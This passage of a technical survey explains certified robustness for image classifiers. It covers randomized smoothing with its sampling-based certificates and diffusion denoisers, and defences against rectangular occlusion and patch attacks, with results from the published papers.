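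$$\mathbb{E}[\text{top score}] > e^{2a}\, \mathbb{E}[\text{best rival score}] + (1 + e^a)\, b.$$

With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.01$ and a best rival score of 0.25, the top score must exceed 0.71. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, and Cohen and colleagues obtained a much larger certified radius from the same noise.

### Certifying by sampling

For a neural network, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

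1. Run $f$ on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run $f$ on $n$ new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$, which exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, return the candidate with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

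The second step needs new copies because the candidate may have won the first round partly by luck, and counting those votes again would bias the estimate upwards.

Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label. If the true probability were $p$, this would happen with probability $p^{100{,}000}$. Setting that equal to 0.001 gives the lower bound

$$\underline{p_A} = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993,$$

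and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.81$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is about 1.9. This is the best result the procedure can give at these settings, even for a base classifier that never errs. If 1% of the copies get another label, the radius drops to about 1.1.

More samples help only slowly, because $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ rises very slowly as $p$ approaches 1:

| Unanimous samples | Certified radius at $\sigma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.001$ |
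|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

In the last row, ten times as much computation adds only 0.26 to the radius. Increasing $\sigma$ raises the limit proportionally, but the base classifier then has to classify noisier images.

The procedure saves effort by setting $p_B$ to $1 - \underline{p_A}$, as if all the other votes went to one class. The more general formula in *Position* (2025) uses a separate upper confidence bound for the runner-up. The results differ when the other votes are spread over many classes. If the lower bound for the top class is 0.4 and the upper bound for the runner-up is 0.1, the simpler procedure abstains, while the general formula gives a radius of about $\sigma/2$.

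### From noisy training to diffusion models

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At $\sigma = 0.5$, its typical L2 size on a CIFAR-10 image is $0.5 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 28$, while the certified radius is at most 1.9. An ordinary network does badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on them. On 500 ImageNet test images, their ResNet-50 classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, the certified accuracy was 12%. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one number in the image from 0 to 255, or 1,000 numbers by 8 each.

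Later work avoided training on noise by removing the noise before classification. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so a denoiser followed by an ordinary network is as acceptable as a single network. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. These models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and they learn to do so by estimating clean images from noisy ones. A diffusion model's training images have the form $\sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, where $a_t$ depends on the step $t$. To match this form, the defence multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{a_t}$ and chooses the step at which

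$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1 - a_t}{a_t}.$$

For $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, this gives $a_t = 0.8$. The model then estimates the clean image in one step instead of the usual hundreds, and an off-the-shelf classifier labels the result.

The single step saves time, and Carlini and colleagues also found it more accurate than the usual random multi-step process. One step gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while repeated steps add sharp details that may belong to another class. A deterministic multi-step method was more accurate than either, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per image. It raised the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 classifier on images with noise level $\sigma = 1.0$ from 35.8% to 53.8%.

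The table compares certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent. Carlini and colleagues measured their own on 1,000 test images, using 10,000 samples per image, and took the others from earlier papers.

| Method | L2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 16 | – | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Best later method trained for smoothing, to 2022 | 57 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
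| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

At a radius of 0.5, the gain is 14 points, about ten times the standard error. Carlini and colleagues claim the best results at radii up to 2, but their table shows an earlier method slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, and ten points ahead at 3.0. They suspect that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image, even when run for only one step.

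Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had also been pretrained on extra data, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. They ran a fairer test on CIFAR-10, with a diffusion model and classifier trained on that dataset alone. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 55.7% without further training of the classifier and 63.8% after further training on denoised images. The best earlier result without extra data was 60.4%. So the diffusion model seems to improve certified accuracy, but by less than the ImageNet comparison suggests. Part of its advantage over earlier denoisers comes from training on many noise levels. When the diffusion model was trained only on $\sigma = 0.5$, an ordinary classifier labelled 60.1% of the denoised images correctly at that level, compared with 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

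### Adapting the noise and the classifier

Each entry in the table uses whichever of three noise levels works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row. The ImageNet model with 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 uses $\sigma = 0.25$ and certifies nothing at 1.0, because with 10,000 samples its certified radius cannot exceed 0.8. With $\sigma = 1.0$, the certified accuracy at 0.5 falls to 50%.

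One remedy is to choose $\sigma$ separately for each image, but an attacker could then change the image so that the system picks a different $\sigma$, and the theorem would no longer apply. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate still holds if $\sigma$ is constant near the image. The method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose $\sigma$ and certifies that choice within some radius $R_\sigma$. The final radius is the smaller of $R_\sigma$ and the ordinary certified radius for the label. The two certificates share the failure probability, with negligible effect on the radius. In the example of 100,000 unanimous samples, halving $\alpha$ lowers the radius only from 1.91 to 1.89.

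On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative gains in certified accuracy of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 over earlier methods that vary the noise. On ImageNet, they report relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. A relative gain of 20% would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to 48%. Prediction with their method takes about 60% more computation.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) worked on the classifier instead. The denoised image equals the clean one plus $\sigma$ times the error in the diffusion model's noise estimate. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that denoised images moved further from the clean ones as $\sigma$ grew, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They therefore use a search like PGD to find the noise that makes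 the classifier perform worst on the denoised image, and train the classifier on that image. They report the best certified accuracies yet for L2 perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Another option is to denoise each noisy copy several times and classify it by a vote over the results. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered clean accuracy. On easy images, voting raises the share of noisy copies that are classified correctly, which increases the certified radius.

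### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a graphics processor. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, 100,000 samples would take two minutes on a faster processor. Both times are below the 1,000-second limit per image given to α,β-CROWN in the experiments described earlier, and randomized smoothing can certify far larger networks. But it is too slow for a system that must certify every image as it arrives.

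Predicting a label takes less computation than also certifying a radius. Cohen and colleagues classified 100 noisy copies of each image and returned the most common class only if a statistical test showed that its lead over the runner-up was unlikely to be chance. On ImageNet this took 0.15 seconds per image and gave 65% accuracy. The program abstained on 12% of images, and on 1% when they used 10,000 copies.

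Reducing the computation needed for the radius itself has proved harder. According to *RRISE* (2026), methods that reuse information across related classifiers reduce the average computation but still need noisy runs for each new image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes an attempt to replace the samples with a learned predictor of the vote counts, and notes that this approach lacks a formal guarantee.

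*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need a single run, though one version also uses 50 noisy runs to choose the label, for a total of 51 instead of 2,000. These certificates have only a marginal guarantee, which limits the rate of wrong certificates on average over images like those used for calibration, whereas ordinary smoothing limits the failure probability for each image. I would not treat the two as interchangeable in security, since an attacker may be able to choose the images on which the marginal certificates fail.

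### A guarantee with a failure probability

*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes networks with deterministic certificates, argues that even a failure rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing where the guarantee must be absolute. It adds that lowering the rate further would require many more samples.

The second point is less serious than it sounds, because $\alpha$ can be made much smaller with little loss of radius. In the example with 100,000 unanimous samples, lowering $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the number of samples would restore it. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to $\alpha$. The failure probability can never be zero, so the objection still holds for anyone who needs strict proof. Most other users can probably accept a one-in-a-million chance of failure, which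 is likely smaller than the chance of a bug in the verifier.

### The base network remains vulnerable

As with other certificates for a larger procedure, the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier $g$, not the base network $f$ alone. This matters little if the aim is a robust system, and it lets the designer switch to a better base network when one appears. But smoothing cannot show whether an existing network is safe to use as it is.

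The deployed program only approximates $g$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, a perturbation of size 0.6, which is within the certified radius, can reduce the correct class's share of the votes to 53%. The exact $g$ would still return the correct label. But a program that uses 100 noisy copies and $\alpha = 0.001$ returns a label only if the votes split at least 67 to 33 between two classes, so it will nearly always abstain. An attacker can therefore make the program abstain within the certified radius, but can rarely make it return a wrong label. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a chosen lead.

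### Large images and the L-infinity distance

Most results in the sections on interval bounds and semidefinite relaxations use L-infinity balls. An L-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$ fits inside an L2 ball of radius $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image, so dividing a certified L2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$ gives a certified L-infinity radius.

On CIFAR-10 this conversion works well at small radii. Certifying an L-infinity radius of 2/255 requires an L2 radius of 0.43, and the best model of Carlini and colleagues certifies 65.5% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 91.2%. Its certified accuracy at 2/255 is therefore at least 65.5%, about equal to the 66.04% from interval-based training and α,β-CROWN, and its clean accuracy is higher. Specialised L-infinity methods have no clear lead at this radius, although the model of Carlini and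 colleagues used extra data and its certificates are probabilistic.

Converting an L2 certificate to an L∞ certificate fails on large images. For ImageNet, certifying an L∞ radius of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 12.2. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy samples the same label, $\sigma$ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues had hoped that another kind of noise might suit other distances. Three papers in 2020 showed that for L-infinity the problem lies deeper than the choice of Gaussian noise. The proof in Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all the pixels. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, which varies by about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who raises every pixel by $\varepsilon$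 shifts the sum by $\varepsilon d$, so a change of about $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ per pixel is enough to matter. For independent, symmetric and continuous noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius is at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

On an ImageNet image with $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, this upper bound on the radius is about 2.3/255. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76/255, so other noise of this kind could improve the radius by at most a factor of about three.

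Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. If a noise distribution protects every base classifier, shifting it by any allowed perturbation must leave it almost unchanged, since otherwise some classifier could detect the shift. They deduced that for a fixed L-infinity radius, the noise variance must grow in proportion to $d$ in at least 99% of pixels. Smoothing therefore cannot certify an L-infinity radius much larger than the Gaussian L2 radius divided by $\sqrt{d}$.

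Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, went further and let the noise depend on the image. They require only that for any two images far enough apart, some base classifier can still distinguish them after smoothing. Even then, no method that uses only the label probabilities can certify an L-infinity radius that shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{d}$. A certifier can avoid this limit by using more information about the base classifier, but one such method they discuss is 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing.

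*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the L2 radius equal to $5/\sqrt{d}$ times the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise. If the ball's radius is fixed, the bound shrinks as images get larger. For Gaussian noise with a fixed $\sigma$, however, the ball's radius is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ cancels and the bound is roughly $5\sigma$ for an image of any size. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images are an advantage, because their content remains recognisable under stronger noise.

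Other kinds of noise do help against some other perturbations. For the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes, Yang and colleagues used uniform noise to certify 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 40% for the best earlier method. A sticker or patch usually changes an image by an L2 distance far larger than the Gaussian radii above, and smoothing methods for patches hide most of the image instead of adding noise.

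## Rectangular occlusions as a set of attacks

A rectangular occlusion changes only the pixels inside one axis-aligned rectangle, at a position the attacker chooses. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) proposed it as a simple model of stickers and other objects that cover part of a scene. The attack can turn black pixels white, so a certificate for a small L2 or L-infinity distance covers almost none of these attacks. But the rectangle covers only a small, connected part of the image, and for each position, the set of images the attacker can produce has a simple shape.

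### The set as a union of boxes

To define the set exactly, one has to fix the rectangle's size, the positions it can take and the content it can have. Let $M_p$ be a vector with a 1 for every number inside the rectangle at position $p$ and a 0 everywhere else, and let $c$ hold the new content. The altered image is

$$x' = (1 - M_p) \odot x + M_p \odot c,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the content is arbitrary, each entry of $c$ can be any number from 0 to 1, and the perturbation set is

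$$S(x) = \bigcup_p B_p(x), \qquad B_p(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^n : x'_j = x_j \text{ wherever } (M_p)_j = 0\}.$$

Each $B_p(x)$ is a box, because every number either stays fixed or ranges freely over an interval. A 7 × 7 rectangle on a 32 × 32 image has 32 − 7 + 1 = 26 possible positions in each direction, so the set is a union of 676 boxes. In a colour image, each box has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 free values. These are the sizes for the four rectangles that Wu and colleagues used:

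| Image | Rectangle | Share of image | Positions | Free values per position | Largest L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 7 × 7 | 4.8% | 676 | 147 | 12.1 |
| 32 × 32 | 10 × 5 | 4.9% | 644 | 150 | 12.2 |
| 224 × 224 | 70 × 70 | 9.8% | 24,025 | 14,700 | 121.2 |
| 224 × 224 | 100 × 50 | 10.0% | 21,875 | 15,000 | 122.5 |

A prediction is robust on the union exactly when it is robust on every box, so an image can't be certified if the verifier can't settle even one rectangle position. A verifier can't simply treat the union as one convex set. For example, if a rectangle covers two neighbouring pixels in a row of four black pixels, the attacker can produce (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), but not their average (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which changes all four pixels.

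Fixing the size loses little generality when the content is arbitrary. The attacker can leave some of the covered pixels unchanged, so a certificate for 7 × 7 rectangles also holds for any shape that fits inside one, such as a smaller rectangle, a circle or a heart.

With bounded content, the boxes have shorter sides because each covered number can change by at most $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues wrote their definition this way and noted that a bound of 255, on a scale from 0 to 255, allows any content.

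In a uniform occlusion, the attacker picks one colour for all 49 pixels, so each position has three free values instead of 147. If the colour is fixed in advance, there are only 676 altered images, and a program can check them one by one, as Mohapatra and colleagues did for occluding squares. If the attacker can choose any of the 16.8 million colours in an ordinary image file, there are about 11 billion altered images. With arbitrary content, the same file format allows about $10^{354}$ images at a single position. A small uniform rectangle is generally not a special case of a larger one, so each size needs its own check.

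The positions may also be real-valued. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) let the rectangle's edges fall between pixels and interpolate between the old and new content there. A rectangle seven pixels wide, shifted by 0.3 of a pixel, covers 70% of one column, all of the next six and 30% of the eighth. The altered image then varies continuously with the position, so an attacker can use gradients to move the rectangle.

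With real-valued positions, a certificate must cover infinitely many cases instead of 676. When the content is arbitrary, checking finitely many positions is still enough, because a shifted 7 × 7 rectangle never touches more than 8 × 8 pixels. A certificate for arbitrary 8 × 8 occlusions at their 625 whole-pixel positions therefore covers every real-valued position of a 7 × 7 occlusion. This requires 192 free values per position instead of 147. For uniform occlusions, the same approach is wasteful because it drops the constraint that the occlusion has a single colour.

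### Why distance balls fit the set badly

The simplest way to certify against rectangular occlusions would be to find a distance ball that contains all of them and apply an existing method to it. The L-infinity ball does not work for this, because an occlusion with arbitrary content can change a pixel value by 1, and the L-infinity ball of radius 1 contains every image. Only a classifier that gives every image the same label is robust on that ball.

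The L2 ball is little better. For the 7 × 7 rectangle its radius has to be $\sqrt{147} \approx 12.1$, which also lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers in the image by 56/255 each, seven times the usual L-infinity radius for CIFAR-10. If the numbers in an image vary with a standard deviation of about 0.25, two unrelated images are typically about 20 apart, so the balls around them overlap and the images cannot both be certified at this radius with different labels. In the earlier example, randomized smoothing could certify a radius of at most about 1.9, which is enough to turn one colour pixel from black to white but not two.

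An L0 ball fits the set of rectangular occlusions more closely. If each colour pixel counts once, the ball of radius 49 contains every 7 × 7 occlusion and limits the attacker to 49 altered pixels, but those pixels can be anywhere in the image. There are about $10^{84}$ ways to choose 49 pixels out of 1,024, compared with 676 ways to place the rectangle. Scattered pixels can damage every part of the picture at once, while a single rectangle leaves everything outside it intact. Wu and colleagues also noted the resemblance to L0 attacks, and argued that a connected region better reflects the physical limits on an attacker.

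The set of rectangles has a problem similar to the one with large L-infinity balls, because a rectangle can hide what determines the class. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a 7 × 7 rectangle makes a network read a 45 speed-limit sign as a 30, and covering the right digit could leave a person unsure too. They concede that the rectangles in their face examples, which cover the upper lip or the eyes, make the person harder for a human to recognise.

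*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) avoids this by keeping its 8 × 8 rectangles out of the central 10 × 10 pixels, which leaves 336 of the 625 positions. The true label is then more likely to remain correct, but an attacker has no reason to follow this restriction. When the rectangle can go anywhere, some images may have no certificate because no classifier could be right at every position.

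### Glasses, stickers and printed patches

Three demonstrations motivated the model. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) made a network classify a stop sign as another sign by putting stickers on it. Brown and colleagues designed a single printed patch that can make a network give almost any object a label the attacker chooses. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, date the patch to 2017 and count it as the first of its kind. A later version, LaVAN, was smaller but worked less reliably when rotated or moved.

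People can see all of these objects, unlike faint noise, so the attacker relies on them looking innocent. Wu and colleagues note that most people would take stickers on a stop sign for vandalism, while a poster over the whole sign would look highly suspicious. The need to avoid suspicion limits the object's size, but not necessarily its shape or position. Sharma and colleagues add that in many automated systems no person is watching for suspicious objects.

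The rectangle simplifies the objects used in these three attacks, none of which is exactly a single rectangle. The stop-sign attack uses several small rectangular stickers, so a certificate for one 7 × 7 rectangle doesn't apply to it unless all the stickers fit inside that rectangle. Brown and colleagues' patch is round. Eyeglass frames are thin and wide, so a rectangle large enough to contain them also covers the eyes.

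Wu and colleagues also edited digital images instead of printing stickers. They argued that this gives the attacker an advantage, because a real sticker has to work after printing and from many viewpoints. They therefore treat their accuracies as lower bounds on accuracy against real objects. That is reasonable for the sticker's appearance, but only if the digital attack comes close to the worst case. The attack model also leaves out ways a real photograph can differ outside the sticker, such as in lighting.

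### How the older defences did

Wu and colleagues first tested L-infinity adversarial training and randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise, the two defences they considered most effective at the time. Neither had been designed to handle objects in a scene. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success, and the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

The face experiments used photographs of ten people, with 470 test images. An ordinary network identified 98.94% of these correctly. The adversarial glasses covered 6.5% of the pixels. The most robust adversarially trained network, trained with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, was less than 40% accurate under strong attacks and less than 70% accurate on clean images. Smoothing did worse, with accuracy below 20% even against fairly weak attacks and often close to zero against strong ones.

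The order was reversed on traffic signs. The experiment used 16 classes of American road sign. The attacks targeted 40 stop signs and changed only the places where Eykholt and colleagues had put their stickers. The best adversarially trained network kept 42.5% accuracy after 1,000 attack steps, and the best smoothed classifier kept 62.5%. Most variants of adversarial training did at best slightly better than an undefended network.

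Wu and colleagues considered two explanations, that robustness to distance balls is too hard to learn or that the balls are the wrong model for these attacks. They favoured the second because the same methods worked much better against the attacks they were trained for. One adversarially trained face network kept 73.6% accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, while the undefended network had 0%. A smoothed face network kept 83% accuracy under L2 attacks of size 3.

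The mismatch is mostly one of size. The glasses can change about 9,800 numbers by the full range, an L2 distance of 99, which is more than thirty times that of the largest L2 attack in these experiments. On traffic signs, the best smoothed classifier was already down to 26% accuracy at a distance of 3. Smoothing's failure against the glasses is therefore expected from its theory, and is little evidence about whether their shape makes them especially dangerous.

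### Training on rectangles

"Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification" proposes Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), which is adversarial training with a rectangular attack in place of the L-infinity attack.

The attack has to find both a position and a content. Running PGD at every position would find good content for each, but with 30 steps at 676 positions it takes more than 20,000 gradient computations per image. Wu and colleagues therefore split the search:

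1. Place a plain grey rectangle at each position in turn, and record the loss. To save time, they tried every second pixel in each direction on traffic signs and every fifth on faces.
2. Keep the position with the highest loss.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle at that position only.

A faster variant first adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle. It then tries the grey rectangle only at the positions with the largest sums, using 10 positions for signs and 30 for faces.

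Choosing the position with a grey rectangle and then optimizing the content there can miss the best attack. Suppose the margin is 3. At position A, a grey rectangle lowers it to 1 and the worst content lowers it to 0.5. At position B, grey lowers it only to 2, but the worst content lowers it to −1. The search picks A and finds no error, although one exists at B.

DOA clearly outperformed the older methods on the 40 stop signs. The figures below are accuracies in per cent. The first row is for all 1,148 signs in the validation set, without an attack, and the other rows are for the stop signs alone.

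| Test | No defence | L-infinity adversarial training | Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.25$ | DOA, full position search | DOA, gradient-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signs, clean | 98.69 | 96.95 | 98.22 | 92.51 | 95.82 |
| Stop signs, clean | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop signs, 10 attack steps | 42.5 | 57.5 | 70 | 92 | 85 |
| Stop signs, 100 steps | 32.5 | 45 | 64.5 | 92 | 85.5 |
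| Stop signs, 1,000 steps | 25 | 42.5 | 62.5 | 90.5 | 84 |

The 90.5% deserves some caution because it was measured on only 40 signs, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points, and because it is the best result from 16 DOA settings that Wu and colleagues tried on those signs. The settings differed in their rectangles, searches and numbers of PGD steps. The other 15 had accuracies from 71% to 88.5%, and more PGD steps in training did not consistently help. Still, even the worst setting beat the best smoothed classifier, so the advantage over the older defences is probably real. The most robust network lost about six percentage points of clean accuracy, measured over all signs.

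DOA also did much better than the older defences against the glasses, and it resisted simulated patches on faces. These DOA networks were trained on rectangles covering about a tenth of the image. One had 97.8% accuracy against patches of that size and 81.2% against patches covering 20% of the image, but only 24.2% at 25%. Without a defence, accuracy at the same sizes was 41.2%, 9.8% and 5.8%. The attack is relatively weak because the attacker designs one patch on a few sample images and then applies it at random positions, without adapting it to each image.

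The robustness extended to shapes not used in DOA training, including a triangle and a large heart. It mostly did not extend to faint noise. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, every DOA face network had 0% accuracy, the same as an undefended network. On traffic signs, DOA networks had 39% to 47% accuracy, compared with 25% for an undefended network.

Wu and colleagues reported DOA's accuracy against glasses, stickers, patches, other shapes and noise, but not against the rectangular attack it was trained on. These networks' empirical robust accuracy over the set of rectangles, which one would compare with a certified accuracy, is therefore unknown.

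### Did later attacks weaken DOA?

Li and Ji later criticised the two-stage search for the reason given above and for being slow. They trained a generator, a second network that produces a rectangle's position and content for each image in one pass, 40 to 50 times faster. Against undefended face networks, its success rate with patches covering 2% of the image was 76.4%, compared with 64.5% for the two-stage search. At 10%, both succeeded more than 99% of the time. The two-stage search is thus weakest for small rectangles, and on traffic signs and ImageNet the difference was at most a few points. Li and Ji also report that adversarial training with their generator gives more robust networks than DOA.

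Rao and colleagues let the rectangle move while its content is still changing. After each PGD step, the attack tries shifting the rectangle two pixels up, down, left or right, and keeps the best shift if it raises the loss. They did not attack DOA, but their results for similar training show how much the measured robustness can depend on the attack:

- On CIFAR-10, a network trained on rectangles at random positions had 83.2% accuracy after an attack with 50 steps and 42.8% after one with 1,000.
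- Their most robust CIFAR-10 network, trained with the moving rectangle, had 75.6% accuracy under a short version of the attack and 54.9% under the full one, which used 33 random starts per image.
- On GTSRB, a network trained on rectangles at one fixed position had 97.0% accuracy against attacks at that position. When the attacker could move the rectangle, accuracy fell to 6.1%.

DOA's accuracy on stop signs barely changed between 10 and 1,000 steps, so a lack of steps does not seem to explain its good result. A more serious doubt is that the stickers in that test always stayed where Eykholt and colleagues had put them. DOA varies the occlusion's position during training, which should make it much less fragile than the network in the last example, but a test with fixed stickers cannot confirm that.

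The direct evidence against DOA comes from face recognition. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), whose authors include two of DOA's three inventors, retrained five face-recognition networks with DOA, using 100 people instead of the original study's ten. The architecture from that study kept more than 70% accuracy against glasses and against stickers covering about 20% of the image. But a coloured grid on a cloth face mask fooled four of the five networks more than 70% of the time. For the fifth network, FaceNet, DOA cut the success rate of the face-mask attack from 100% to 24%, but helped considerably less against glasses and stickers.

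*RADAP* (2023) reports a steeper decline, also with 100 people but with a different network. DOA's accuracy was 80.1% on clean images, 30.8% with adversarial rectangles at random places, 24.6% with stickers and 3.2% with glasses. An undefended network's accuracy was 14.1% with the rectangles and almost zero with stickers or glasses. These figures are weak evidence about DOA at its best, because they come from the developers of a rival defence, who had little incentive to tune DOA well, and its low clean accuracy suggests that it may have been trained poorly. But together with the results of Tong and colleagues, they suggest that the original numbers are not typical. DOA's robustness varies a great deal with the network and the attack, as one might expect of a defence without a proof of robustness.

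### The two questions from 2020

Wu and colleagues ended their ICLR 2020 paper with a list of open problems, two of which concern certificates. They asked whether effective methods could certify robustness to rectangular occlusions, and whether the resulting classifiers would work as well in practice as classifiers adversarially trained against attacks found by heuristic search.

An answer to the first question must cover every position and every permitted content, for rectangles large enough to matter. Answering the second requires comparing a certified classifier with an adversarially trained one under the same attack, on the same images and with the same size of rectangle. DOA's 90.5% accuracy cannot serve as the benchmark because it was measured against stickers at fixed places on 40 stop signs.

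## Bounding what a rectangle can do inside a network

A verifier can certify an image against rectangular occlusions by checking one position at a time, because the perturbation set is a union of boxes. If the rectangle has one fixed colour, checking each position takes a single run of the network and gives an exact answer. If its content is arbitrary, the verifier has to bound the margin over every value the covered pixels can take. In published experiments, such bounds have worked only for small rectangles on small images. If the rectangle can also sit between pixels, the positions form a continuous range, so a verifier cannot check them one by one.

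### One fixed colour

Enumerating the altered images uses no relaxation, so it either proves that the label never changes or finds an adversarial example. It also works for any classifier architecture.

Mohapatra and colleagues enumerated squares of increasing size. For a fully connected MNIST network with layers of 1,024 neurons, the average bound on the square's side was 11.1 pixels, and computing it took 0.44 seconds per image. For a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 3.4 pixels and 0.66 seconds. They appear to have tested one randomly chosen wrong class per image, so the smallest square that causes any error may be smaller.

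Enumeration is feasible on large images too. Checking all 24,025 positions of a 70 × 70 rectangle would take about 26 seconds if the network ran as fast as Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network did for randomized smoothing.

The attacker's choice of colour multiplies the number of runs needed. A 5 × 5 rectangle has 576 positions on an MNIST image, so checking all 256 shades of grey takes 147,456 runs, which is manageable for a small network. A 7 × 7 rectangle on a colour image has 11 billion combinations of position and colour, too many to check one by one.

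### Arbitrary content, one position at a time

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certificate for arbitrary content after showing that two other defences fail. Both try to find and suppress an adversarial patch, meaning an arbitrary-content occlusion crafted to cause an error. One blanks out regions where the loss has large gradients, and the other dims regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Against 42 × 42 patches in the corners of ImageNet images, they kept 56% and 78% accuracy when the attacker ignored the defence, but only 13% and 14% when the attacker accounted for it.

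Chiang and colleagues therefore applied interval bound propagation to each position. With the covered values at position $p$ ranging from 0 to 1, neuron $i$ in the first layer has the centre and radius

$$\mu_i = W_i \cdot x_p + b_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j \in p} |W_{ij}|,$$

where $x_p$ is the image with a mid-grey rectangle at $p$, and the sum runs over the covered values. If a 5 × 5 patch covers 25 greyscale pixels whose weights average 0.05 in absolute value, the radius is 0.625. These first-layer limits are exact for each neuron taken alone. The verifier then propagates them as usual, and certifies the image if the lower bounds on the score differences are positive at every position.

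Training on this bound requires repeating the computation for every position at every step. For 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, that would have taken about 15 days on the largest network in the study. Chiang and colleagues instead trained on 10 or 20 positions per image, chosen at random or by a second network that predicts where the bound will be lowest. This shortcut does not weaken the certificates, because the verifier still checks all positions after training.

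The table gives their main results, in per cent. The attack figures come from 400 images per dataset.

| Dataset and patch | Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 2 | Small | 98.5 | 93.9 | 91.6 |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | Small | 92.9 | 66.1 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 | Small | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | Small | 33.9 | 29.1 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 | Large | 65.8 | – | 51.9 |
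| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | Large | 47.8 | – | 30.3 |

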